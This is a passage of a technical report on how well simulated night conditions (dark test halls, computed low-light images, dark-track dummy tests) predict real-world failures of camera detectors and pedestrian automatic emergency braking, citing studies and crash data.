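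The spectrum also affects sharpness. Imatest (2018), a maker of image-testing software, photographed the same chart with a small camera that had no infrared filter, first under white light and then under 850-nanometre light. The near-infrared image was 52% less sharp. A lens focuses the two kinds of light at different distances, and near-infrared light spreads further inside the chip. A hall without near-infrared light can therefore make a camera's images both too dark and too sharp, which have opposite effects on the detector. Imatest also found that charts printed on colour film become almost transparent in near-infrared light, so testers have to check the targets as well as the lamps.

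Testers can correct most of these errors by measuring the lamps' whole spectrum instead of only their lux. Engineers have also proposed a unit called the silux, which weights light by a silicon chip's response, as lux weights it by the eye's. Two lamps with equal silux would give a typical silicon camera similar signals from a grey target, though the hedge could still look different under each.

#### Lamps, walls and distance

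Moonlight is equally strong everywhere in a test area because the moon is so far away, but a lamp's light weakens with distance. In QinetiQ's hall, which is 8 metres high, a small lamp could hang 7 metres above the floor. Level ground 10 metres to the side would receive only 19% as much light as the floor directly below the lamp. The top of the head of a 1.8-metre-tall person standing under the lamp would receive 1.8 times as much light as the floor there. Targets near the lamp are therefore too easy to detect and those far from it too hard, unless the testers measure the light at each position and score the targets accordingly.

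A nearby lamp also casts the wrong shadows. If an object 2 metres above the floor blocks the moon, its shadow has a blurred edge about 2 centimetres wide. With a lamp 30 centimetres across and 7 metres above the floor, the edge is 12 centimetres wide. An overcast sky casts almost no shadows because its light comes from all directions, but a single projector reproducing overcast starlight would cast them. Shadows can hide a person's legs or make a parked car easier to notice, so this error can make the test harder or easier than real night, depending on the scene.

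Reflections from walls usually make a test too easy. In a closed room whose surfaces reflect half the light, reflections roughly double the average illuminance. Matt black surfaces that reflect 5% of the light raise it by only about 5%. A perfectly black hall would make the test slightly too hard, because outdoors the air scatters some moonlight into the shadows.

Testing at short distances also makes detection easier. In thin mist with a visibility of 2 kilometres, a target 400 metres away keeps about 46% of its contrast with the background. A one-tenth scale model of it at 40 metres keeps 92%, even if the testers fill the hall with the same mist. They can reduce the model's contrast to compensate, but that does not reproduce the glow of street lamps or headlamps in the mist between the camera and the target.

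A hall with steady lamps also doesn't test how quickly a camera adjusts to changing light. When a cloud covers the moon, the camera has to lengthen its exposure or raise its gain, the factor by which it amplifies the signal, and its images are too dark until it does. Cameras that adjust slowly therefore perform better in the hall than they would outdoors. Testers can easily fix this by programming the lamps to dim and brighten like a night with broken cloud.

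#### Thermal scenes

A hall also lacks the hours of cooling that shape a thermal image at night. Outdoors, surfaces lose heat to a clear sky and cool at different rates. If each loses 70 watts per square metre, a steel panel 1 millimetre thick initially cools by about 1 degree a minute, while a concrete slab 10 centimetres thick cools by just over 1 degree an hour. By midnight, the scene contains both warm and cool surfaces. In a hall that has been closed all day, the floor, the walls and a parked truck are at nearly the same temperature.

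A person then stands out against an unusually plain background, and the detector has few warm stones or patches of road to mistake for people, so the test overstates recall and understates false alarms. For a parked truck, the test can understate recall, because the truck may be almost invisible in the hall but visible outdoors, where it has cooled faster than the road. Heated panels can reproduce individual temperature differences, but a whole landscape would need a great many of them.

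### Why a darkened daytime photograph is not a night image

Software that multiplies every pixel of a daytime photograph by a small number also shrinks the noise. Suppose a pixel collects 10,000 electrons by day, with shot noise of 100 electrons, or 1% of the signal. Dividing the pixel value by 1,000 simulates a signal of 10 electrons but leaves the noise at 1%. A real pixel that collects 10 electrons, in a camera with a read noise of 1.5 electrons, has noise of 35%. The darkened photograph looks like night, but its noise relative to the signal is 35 times lower than in a real night image.

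A daytime photograph darkened to simulate night keeps the sun's shadows, the unlit lamps and the colours of day, such as the bluish light of the sky in shaded areas. The camera has also already adjusted the colours, smoothed the noise, sharpened the edges and compressed the file for a bright scene. At night it performs these steps on a noisy signal, so smoothing can erase a distant person and sharpening can turn noise into false edges. Darkening a finished photograph cannot reproduce either effect, because the camera processed the image before it was darkened.

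A better method starts from raw data, the sensor's readings before the camera processes them. The software converts each reading into an electron count, lowers the count, adds shot and read noise, and then applies the camera's processing. If only a finished photograph is available, the software can first estimate the raw data by approximately reversing the processing, as in *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026), which also darkens some parts of the picture more than others to imitate the shadows under a bridge. The estimate is imperfect because it cannot recover detail lost to compression or overexposure.

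*DarkQA* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about indoor scenes, separates the effects of dimming and noise. It has two versions of each image at five levels of darkness, one only dimmed and the other with sensor noise added to reconstructed raw data. For extreme darkness, the software divides the signal by 100 to 300, adds shot noise and multiplies the signal back up. Dividing by 100 reduces a pixel's 5,000 electrons to 50, with shot noise of 7. Amplification raises this noise to the equivalent of about 700 electrons, compared with 71 in the original. The picture is as bright as before but ten times noisier, so a lower score must come from the noise.

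The noise formula matters too. Many programs draw shot and read noise together from a bell curve, which is accurate in bright light. According to *ELVIS* (2025), a study of software that outlines objects in dark video, this approximation fails in low light, but many studies still use it because it is simple. Under a quarter moon, the earlier example pixel collects 0.3 electrons on average. A bell curve for the shot noise alone would give 29% of such pixels an impossible negative number of electrons. In an ordinary camera, a read noise of 1.5 electrons hides most of this error. The error matters much more in sensors that can count single photons.

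### Detectors on real and computed darkness

Simply darkening photographs can make detectors look far more robust to low light than they are. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues, 2023) reduced the brightness of ordinary photographs to a fifth, and four detectors lost only 3 to 5 points out of 100 in mean average precision. On ExDark's real low-light photographs, the same detectors scored 14 to 32 points lower than on the original bright ones. The two collections show different scenes, so darkness does not explain the whole gap, but a tester relying on the darkened photographs would have expected a much smaller loss.

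Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, made a closer comparison. They tested a pedestrian detector trained on raw data, using images from a single model of Sony camera. They paired 500 people photographed in normal light with 500 photographed in real low light, matching them by size because the detector did much worse on small people. They then darkened each normal-light image until the person in it had the same average number of electrons per pixel as their partner in the low-light image. They ran the comparison three times with different people. The table gives the detector's mean average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, with the standard deviation between runs.

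| Low-light images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Computed with sensor noise, gain matched | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
| Computed by even dimming, gain matched | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Computed by even dimming, gain unchanged | 0.26 ± 0.01 |

With sensor noise and the right gain, the computed images gave almost the same average score as real ones. The gain mattered more than the noise. The wrong gain lowered the score for evenly dimmed images by 0.07, while leaving out the noise raised it by only 0.02. These results do not justify dimming finished photographs, because even the simplest version in this experiment worked on raw data.

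The scores agreed less closely when a box had to overlap the label by at least 75%. The detector then scored 0.24 on real images and 0.29 on the computed ones with noise. Pais and colleagues suggest that the labels may be partly responsible, since people draw less accurate boxes on dark images and the computed images keep their daytime labels. Even where average scores are similar, errors could be cancelling out. The computed images kept their daytime shadows and had no headlamp glare, and the detector's score alone is not enough to determine how much each of these mattered.

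The team also used computed images, in which they could set the light level exactly, to study levels that were rare in the real data. On real images, the detector's score varied little, staying between 0.28 and 0.35 in all ten brightness groups. But the darkest group included light levels from 3 to 34 electrons per pixel, so the group's score might not show a drop at the lowest levels.

| Average electrons per pixel on the person | Gain unchanged | Gain raised to compensate |
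|---|---|---|
| 235 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

At 11 electrons, raising the gain quadrupled the score with the same amount of light. This also matters for tests in dark halls, because a hall with steady lamps tests the camera only after the gain has risen (right column). When a cloud passes outdoors, a camera that adjusts slowly briefly works in low light before its gain rises (middle column).

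### Filters labelled "night vision" and "thermal"

Some studies change the appearance of a photograph without modelling light or a sensor. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used the KIIT-MiTA dataset. It contains 1,700 drone photographs with more than 4,100 labelled objects, such as soldiers, tanks and other vehicles. They made four versions of the dataset with standard image filters and trained a separate copy of a small detector, YOLOv11-small, on each.

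| Version | How the team made it | mAP50 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Night Vision" | Grey picture with raised brightness and contrast and a green tint | 0.701 | 0.662 |
| "ObscuraVision" | Slight blur, light fog and small contrast changes | 0.694 | 0.555 |
| "Thermal Vision" | Grey picture recoloured from dark to bright | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Grey scale | Colour removed | 0.603 | 0.671 |

The "night vision" pictures are brighter than the grey ones and have no photon noise, halos or moonlight. Shuvo and colleagues made them from grey pictures by changing the brightness, contrast and tint, so they contain no information that the grey pictures lack. Their higher mAP50 must therefore come from how the detector trained on each version, not from darkness. The versions rank differently on recall, where grey scale comes first. The team reports one result per version, so readers can't tell how much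 the scores would vary between training runs.

The "thermal" filter has a more basic problem, which is that a colour photograph contains no temperature measurements and a filter can't add them. The filter makes pale objects look hot and dark objects look cold, so a white van that has been parked all day appears hotter than a black one with its engine running. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, explains that thermal images differ greatly from what people see, because human vision depends on how much light objects reflect.

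The experiment shows that this detector, after retraining, can find many of the objects in recoloured photographs. The study had no version in the original colours, so it did not measure how much the filters reduced accuracy. It also compared colour filters rather than cameras and used no real night-vision or thermal images, so its data cannot support Shuvo and colleagues' conclusion that night vision is the most suitable option where accuracy matters most.

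### What Kitware has and has not validated

In *Validation and Trust* (2026), Kitware gives the status of each kind of check on its NRTK toolkit as of February 2026. It had verified that the algorithms do the intended mathematics, that the same settings give the same output, and that the software rejects invalid settings. It listed operational realism, comparison with real-world data and independent validation as still in progress. Kitware had therefore established that the software applies a given amount of blur or noise correctly, but not yet that the result matches what a camera would record in the corresponding real conditions.

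Kitware calls the results "indicative rather than authoritative". It recommends NRTK for early screening, comparing models and finding possible failures, but says it is unsuitable as the only evidence that a model works, for regulatory certification, or for precise predictions of real performance. The default settings assume visible-light colour images, so simulating an infrared camera requires suitable optical values from the tester. NRTK also does not model the full physics of every kind of sensor.

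The toolkit can apply several alterations one after another, and Kitware warns that the result may differ from conditions in which the effects occur together. The order alone can make a large difference. Suppose the software adds random noise of 6 units to each pixel and blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours. If it blurs first, the noise stays at 6 units, but if it adds the noise first, the averaging reduces it to 2. In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the chip adds its noise, so a simulation that adds noise first would make the detector's task too easy.

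Kitware is also checking how its alterations change embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent images. It wants stronger alterations to produce steady and interpretable changes. This check can help find software faults, but it does not establish realism, because a program that made every night image twice as noisy as it should be could also produce steady changes. Kitware's plan to compare computed long-range video with real video taken at known distances is a better test, because the comparison can show where the software is wrong.

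### Reproducing only what changes the detector's output

It is reasonable to require simulated images to match real ones only in the features that change what the detector reports. If the detector draws the same boxes with the same confidence whether a shadow's edge is 2 or 12 centimetres wide, testers can ignore that difference. But they have to measure which features matter, because neither a person's impression nor a general measure of image quality is a reliable guide.

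Measures of image fidelity compare two sets of images without running the detector. One of the simplest, total variation distance, compares histograms, which record the share of pixels at each brightness:

D = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p is the share of pixels at a given brightness in the real image, q is the share in the simulated one, and the sum covers every brightness level. A distance of 0 means the histograms are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (Mergaert, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used this distance to check simulated images from a camera that counts single photons. After the simulator was adjusted for each light level, the distance was 0.134 at 1.85 lux and between 0.020 and 0.025 at three darker levels, down to 0.05 lux. The match is close, but a histogram does not record where the pixels are, so shuffling an image's pixels would make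 every object unrecognisable without changing the histogram.

Other measures compare the noise in more detail but still predict a detector's score only roughly. In *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline*, Lin, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small detector on photographs with four kinds of computed noise, then tested them on real low-light images. They also measured how closely each kind of noise resembled real noise in a separate collection of photographs. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the statistical distributions of the noise, and Fréchet inception distance, which compares features that a neural network extracts from it. Lower values mean a closer match.

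| Noise in the training images | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Fréchet inception distance | Average precision on real images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal random noise everywhere | 0.458 | 259 | 18.5 |
| Shot and read noise | 0.358 | 255 | 25.2 |
| "Starlight" generator, a neural network | 0.444 | 253 | 25.3 |
| The team's method, with five kinds of noise | 0.347 | 211 | 29.9 |

The most realistic noise produced the best detector. But the starlight generator had a much worse divergence than plain shot and read noise, and the resulting detectors scored the same. The detection test used only 16 scenes, and the team took the correct answers from a detector run on clean versions of the images, not from people. Lin and colleagues note that their method leaves out blur and in-camera noise reduction.

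Defence researchers have had similar trouble with quality measures. In *Augmenting Enhanced Video Quality Assessment (AeVQA) and Enhanced Video Quality Control (eVQC)*, a specification for contract work up to March 2023, Dstl said that its earlier video-quality scores had "very little correlation" with results from a detection dataset. Newer scores that accounted for detail and naturalness did much better, though thermal clips remained a problem. Redactions hide what the dataset contained. Dstl also asked the contractor to investigate how human and machine performance differ on the same task. This matters for simulated night because an image that looks realistic to a person may still mislead a detector.

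#### Removing one feature at a time

A more direct method is to remove one feature from the simulation and measure how the results change. Mergaert and colleagues did this with their photon-counting camera, which has only 64 by 48 pixels. They trained software on simulated images of handwritten digits, tested it on simulated and real images of 64 other digits, then repeated the process with simplified versions of the camera model. The full model includes dark counts, which are false detections that occur without light, and crosstalk, in which a detection in one pixel triggers another in a neighboring pixel. These are the results at 0.15 lux.

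| Camera model used for training | Correct on simulated images | Correct on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 61 of 64 | 60 of 64 |
| No crosstalk | 61 | 56 |
| Same dark-count rate in every pixel | 61 | 47 |
| Shot noise only | 61 | 24 |
| No dark counts | 61 | 21 |

All five versions scored 61 on their own simulated images, so a team without real images could not have told the good simulator from the bad ones. Dark counts mattered far more than crosstalk. Their pattern also mattered, since spreading the same average number evenly over the pixels reduced the number of correct answers by 13. Leaving out noise mattered more in dimmer light. The version with only shot noise got 55 real digits right at 1.85 lux and 24 at 0.15 lux. A simulator that works well at dusk may be unsuitable for a darker night.

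Mergaert and colleagues tested simulated images as training material, on a much simpler task than finding a person from a drone. To test an existing detector, a team would keep the detector fixed and change only the images. It could film surveyed targets on a real night, log the light, and then simulate the same scenes on a computer or rebuild them in a hall. The team would compare which targets the detector found in the real and simulated images, its confidence score for each, and its false alarms. It would then change one feature at a time, such as the lamps' near-infrared output, the haze or the read noise.

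The team also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing changes. Suppose recall differs by up to 3 percentage points between repeated real runs. If removing haze from the simulation changes recall by 1 point, the team can probably leave it out at that distance. If replacing filament lamps with LEDs changes recall by 9 points, the team has to reproduce the lamps' spectrum accurately. The team should also change some features together, because haze might matter only when the image is already noisy.

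The results apply only to the detector and range of conditions tested. After retraining, a detector may start to rely on something it previously ignored, so the team has to repeat at least the most important comparisons. The method also covers only the features that someone thinks to vary.

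## Do failures found in simulation match failures in the field?

A simulated night can look wrong and still show which pedestrians a detector will miss, or look convincing while the detector passes tests it would fail outdoors. Testers have to compare results from the same conditions in simulation and in the field to find out which has happened. Each comparison has one of four outcomes.

| | Fails in the field | Works in the field |
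|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | Failure in both | Simulation-only failure |
| Works in simulation | Field-only failure | Failure in neither |

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls failures that occur only in the field "false confidence" and failures that occur only in simulation "false alarms". A false alarm in this sense is a mistake in the test, not a box that a detector draws around nothing.

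Failures that occur only in simulation waste engineers' time and can keep a useful system out of service. Engineers may also retrain the detector to cope with a quirk of the simulator, which can make the detector perform worse outdoors. But the team has a reason to investigate these failures, and an outdoor run will usually show that they don't occur there.

Failures that occur in the field but not in simulation matter most for a decision to deploy, because the team has no reason to look for them. The system passed the simulated tests of those conditions, so the results count in favour of deploying it. The team may not discover such a failure until a car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

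### A model car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared failures directly. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles, and built a digital copy of the car and the tracks. The car had a camera and a depth sensor that measured distances up to 5 metres. They tested it in four settings:

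- Software only: a simulated car with simulated sensors.
- Vehicle in the loop: the real car drove on the real track, but its driving software received simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- Mixed reality: the real car used its real sensors, and the computer added simulated obstacles to their data.
- Real world: the car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

The study tested two driving programs. The end-to-end program, based on the DAVE-2 network, converts camera images directly into driving commands. Its developers trained it on nearly 180,000 real images from the first of two rooms. The modular program finds obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and steers along it.

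The easy course had obstacles on straight sections. The hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a busier background and narrower lane markings. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Program and course | Real world | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
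| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Across all courses, the car failed 7 of 29 real runs (24%) and 5 of 29 software-only runs (17%). Those rates are fairly close, but no row of the table has failures in both columns. A team relying on the software tests would have tried to fix the end-to-end program on a course where the real car drove without trouble, and found nothing wrong with the modular program.

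Mixed reality reproduced the real failure counts on every course. On the hard course, the modular program also hit obstacles in the same place as in the real runs, although it left the lane at slightly different points. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, it failed twice, but it hit a different obstacle and left the lane somewhere else, so counting those failures as matches would overstate how well that test reproduced the real runs.

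The researchers also measured how far each path strayed from the real one, using the Fréchet distance. This is often explained as the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end program on the hard course, the distance was 3.25 metres in software and 0.30 metres in mixed reality, on a track 4 metres across.

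#### Where the mismatches came from

Most of the mismatches came from the simulated sensor data. The simulated car also turned left too tightly, with a radius 45% too small. Putting the real car in the loop removed that error, but the end-to-end program still failed all five runs on the hard course because it had learned from real pictures and the simulated ones were too different.

For the modular program, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The four real failures with the depth sensor had therefore come from perception, and the software test had missed them because its simulated depth data were unrealistically good.

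The same two errors could occur in a simulated night. Simulated images with too little noise would hide real misses, and images with unfamiliar noise could cause misses that never happen outdoors. But the experiment did not include darkness, so it is evidence only about perception in general. It also used one model car, a simulator that was not fully photorealistic, and only three runs per setting in the new room. The researchers think these limits may have widened the gap between simulation and reality, though they expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators.

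Mixed reality could be useful at night. A team could film a dark road with the real camera and add a computed pedestrian, keeping the real noise, glare and exposure in the rest of the picture. The software would have to add the pedestrian to the raw data with matching photon noise, because a clean figure on a grainy background could be too easy to detect. It would also have to place the figure accurately. In the model-car study, the boxes around one real obstacle and its simulated copy had an overlap of 0.90 at 1.2 metres. With two obstacles at 1.6 metres, the overlap was 0.29, below the 0.5 usually required for a match.

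### Studies of realism seldom compare failures

Much of the research on the reality gap doesn't address whether simulated and real tests give the same pass-or-fail result. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies of automated driving from 4,195 publications for their 2026 survey. About 76% of the 235 tried to reduce the gap, and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. Only 61 used more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

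A study that measures only how closely simulated images resemble real ones can't show whether the remaining differences change a test result. Using several types of measure helps, but according to the survey, it still does not establish which difference caused which failure. The survey covers automated driving as a whole and does not single out night.

Engineers in the industry describe similar problems. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving, at nine companies in six countries. Two of them, a system analyst at a vehicle manufacturer and a senior engineer at a technology company, described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully in simulation. A simulated night depends on all three, although the paper doesn't report either of them discussing night in particular.

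The interviewees judged a simulator by whether it suited its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing what its camera detects. The interviewees knew of no established way to decide when a set of test scenarios was realistic or complete enough.

Some failures appear only in the field for reasons unrelated to the images. One engineer told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after developers convert and compress it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer. A team that tests the original model on a desktop machine could simulate the night perfectly and still miss those failures. Another interviewee described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions, so a single test under matching conditions may not reveal them. These first-hand accounts are useful, but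 the study interviewed only nine people, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts.

The closest evidence on darkness is an experiment by Pais and colleagues, in which a detector's average score was almost the same on real low-light images and simulated ones. The two sets showed different people, so the experiment can't be used to tell whether the detector would miss the same people in both. The DarkVision dataset would allow that comparison, because it has a bright and a dark image of each scene taken at the same instant. A tester could darken the bright image by computer, run the detector on the real and simulated dark images, and check whether it made the same mistakes on each object. This would test how well the software simulates a shortage of light, but not headlamp glare or moonlit shadows.

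### Night braking on the track and on the road

Automatic braking for pedestrians is the best case for studying whether failures in simulation also occur in the field, because it has both controlled tests and crash records. The simulation is physical, with a dummy crossing a dark track.

The 27% figure at the start of this report comes from *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), which used nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. The study compared cars with and without automatic emergency braking among models that offered it as an option. One method compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year, and the other compared them with a type of crash that the system could not affect. The estimated reductions were 25% and 27%, so the choice of method made little difference to the estimated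 overall benefit.

The results by lighting come from a smaller group of nearly 650 crashes with detailed records. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) gives these reductions in the odds of a pedestrian crash:

| Conditions | Reduction with pedestrian braking |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, no artificial light | No difference |
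| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |

Cicchino writes, more cautiously than the press release, that there was no evidence that the system was effective in the dark without street lighting. A small benefit could have gone undetected in so few crashes. Unlit roads also tend to have higher speed limits, so speed may explain part of the result. The difference between lit and unlit roads is still large, and it matters because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

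At the time, IIHS rated pedestrian braking only in daylight, and nearly half the systems it tested on 2021 models earned the top rating. These tests missed a weakness across many car models that appeared only in the field, in later crash records.

Tests on a dark track do reveal the weakness. When IIHS tested eight small SUVs in full darkness with low beams on, the seven with cameras fell on average from the top rating, "superior", to the lowest, "basic". The eighth, which used only radar, did about as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime result was the worst of the eight. Good headlamps did not guarantee a good score, since the two worst performers on low beams both had headlamps that IIHS rated good. A Toyota C-HR with poor headlamps beat all the other cars.

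*Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) reports the same overall result from a larger analysis, which used 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. According to Kidd and Spivey's summary, the systems on average responded later and slowed less at night with low beams than by day or at night with high beams.

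Dark-track tests and crash records both show that these systems do worse without street lighting. This is good evidence that a controlled dark test can reveal a real weakness, but it compares only averages. A stricter check would compare each model's dark-track score with its crash record on unlit roads, to see whether the cars that fail on the track are also the ones that hit people.

#### Newer crash data

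Later crash studies don't yet show whether night braking has improved on real roads. The largest come from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA that the American non-profit MITRE runs. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that cars with pedestrian braking had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. That group includes cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs as well as pedestrians, so the 9% can't be compared directly with Cicchino's 27%.

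PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions in which cars with these systems appear unusually often in crashes. Its main finding for pedestrian braking was that, among 7,447 frontal crashes that injured or possibly injured someone outside a vehicle, cars with the system were overrepresented when that person was aged 15 to 19. The study recorded whether a car had the system, but not whether it was switched on or working, and did not measure how effective the system was.

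The crash data also end in September 2023 and include no car newer than model year 2023. The four cars that AAA tested at night in 2025 were from model years 2024 and 2025. Their better track results are a reason to expect fewer crashes on unlit roads, but the crash data are too old to confirm this.

### What a standard dummy leaves out

In IIHS's standard test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. The clothing experiment by Kidd and Spivey shows that a result with one outfit is a poor guide to results with others. IIHS published the average speed reductions for the two cars that had trouble, using low beams and road lighting of 0, 10 and 20 lux.

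| Clothing | Honda CR-V at 0 / 10 / 20 lux | Mazda CX-5 at 0 / 10 / 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The effect of clothing depended on the lighting. On the unlit road, the Mazda's speed reduction was 23 percentage points greater for the dummy in the jacket than in plain black. With the dummy in black, 20 lux of road lighting increased the speed reduction by 54 points. If the two effects simply added up, the car would have stopped for the jacket at 20 lux, but it slowed by only 62%, less than it did for plain black at that light level. With so few runs, the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a tester who varied light and clothing separately would have predicted the wrong result for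 the combination.

The Honda had an "advanced" rating, the second highest, in IIHS's earlier night tests, yet it hit the dummy in 84% of the runs in this experiment. The two results are compatible because the rating also covers high beams and a lower speed, and most runs in the experiment used clothing that the rating tests don't use. But a buyer could easily have assumed that the rating applied to pedestrians in general.

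Kidd and Spivey wondered whether reflective strips would work better on bright safety clothing than on black clothing. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) partly answers this. AAA dressed its dummy in the type of fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that American road workers wear. It drove each car at the dummy five times in each condition at 25 mph. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting.

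| Car | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 avoided | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

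At night, the Malibu did better with high-visibility clothing, while the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any run, although the bottom row suggests that the clothing made almost no difference. Five runs are too few to be sure that the clothing made the Accord worse. The Accord responded in three of five runs with standard clothing, and if clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the standard group by chance about one time in 12. In daytime, the Accord avoided the dummy in every run with both outfits, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

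Test dummies differ from real pedestrians in much more than clothing. AAA's dummy represents an average adult man, 71 inches (180 centimetres) tall, who crosses at a right angle at a steady 5 km/h. Real pedestrians also push prams, carry umbrellas, walk in groups, bend down to pick something up and stop halfway across. Track testers can't stage all of these at several light levels, but software could vary them easily, so clothing and posture are well suited to simulation.

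The simulated clothing would have to reflect light correctly, though. Ordinary cloth scatters light in all directions, while reflective tape sends most of it back towards the lamp it came from. The tape's brightness therefore depends on the angle at the tape between the headlamp and the camera. If the camera is 80 centimetres above the headlamps, that angle is about 1 degree when the pedestrian is 40 metres away and almost 5 degrees at 10 metres. If engineers model the tape as white cloth, it will look much too dim from a distance, and the simulation could miss the failure that Kidd and Spivey found.

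### A detector that was wrong and confident

In 2021, General Daniel Simpson described a test in which a US Air Force missile detector was right about 25% of the time on images from a second sensor, although its confidence implied that it was right about 90% of the time. Simpson attributed the problem to the change in viewing conditions, not darkness. Both figures are approximate and come from his public remarks, which did not include the number of images or the definition of a correct detection.

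The case is still relevant to night testing because teams may want to use confidence scores as a warning. They could have a person check every detection that scores below 0.8, which works if scores fall when the detector is likely to be wrong. With this missile detector, most of the wrong detections would probably have scored too high to be checked.

Testers should compare the accuracy of the detector's confidence scores, as well as its detections, between simulation and the field. About nine in ten boxes that score about 0.9 should be correct, both in simulated darkness and outdoors. If nine in ten are correct in simulation but only five in ten are correct outdoors, testing in simulation has failed to reveal a serious problem, even if the detector finds the same number of targets in both.

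### What would count as evidence of transfer

Good evidence starts with paired runs. A team reproduces each outdoor run in a hall or on a computer, then counts how many runs failed in both settings, only outdoors, only in simulation, or in neither. The example below compares two simulators against the same 200 outdoor runs, 30 of which failed.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures in simulation | 30 | 30 |
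| Failures in both | 24 | 4 |
| Simulation-only failures | 6 | 26 |
| Field-only failures | 6 | 26 |
| Failures in neither | 164 | 144 |

Both simulators give the correct average failure rate, 15%. Simulator A found 24 of the 30 field failures. Simulator B found four, about as many as it would have found by marking 30 runs as failures at random. Simulator B still agrees with the field in 148 of 200 runs, or 74%, because most runs succeed in both. Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare, and the team should report how many of the field failures the simulation found.

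The team also needs to repeat some outdoor runs, because real results vary too. The modular program in the model-car study failed four of eight real runs on the same course. When a system fails half the time at random, two real runs match only half the time, and no simulator could predict single runs more reliably than that. In such cases, the team should compare failure rates over many repeats.

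A team should record its predictions from simulation before the field trial. If it already knows where the detector failed, it can adjust the simulated haze, noise or lamps until the failures match, and that match is weak evidence that the simulation will predict failures on another night. IIHS developed its night test after the crash study had exposed the problem, so the agreement between them is not a successful prediction. Its testing manager, David Aylor, suggested in 2022 that some manufacturers were already improving their systems' performance at night, which can be checked against future crash records.

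A useful record includes the definition of a failure, the software version the team will test, and the expected result for each combination of light, distance and target. The team should then choose some of the outdoor runs at random, including ones where it expects no failure, much as Euro NCAP's laboratories check a random selection of manufacturers' predictions.

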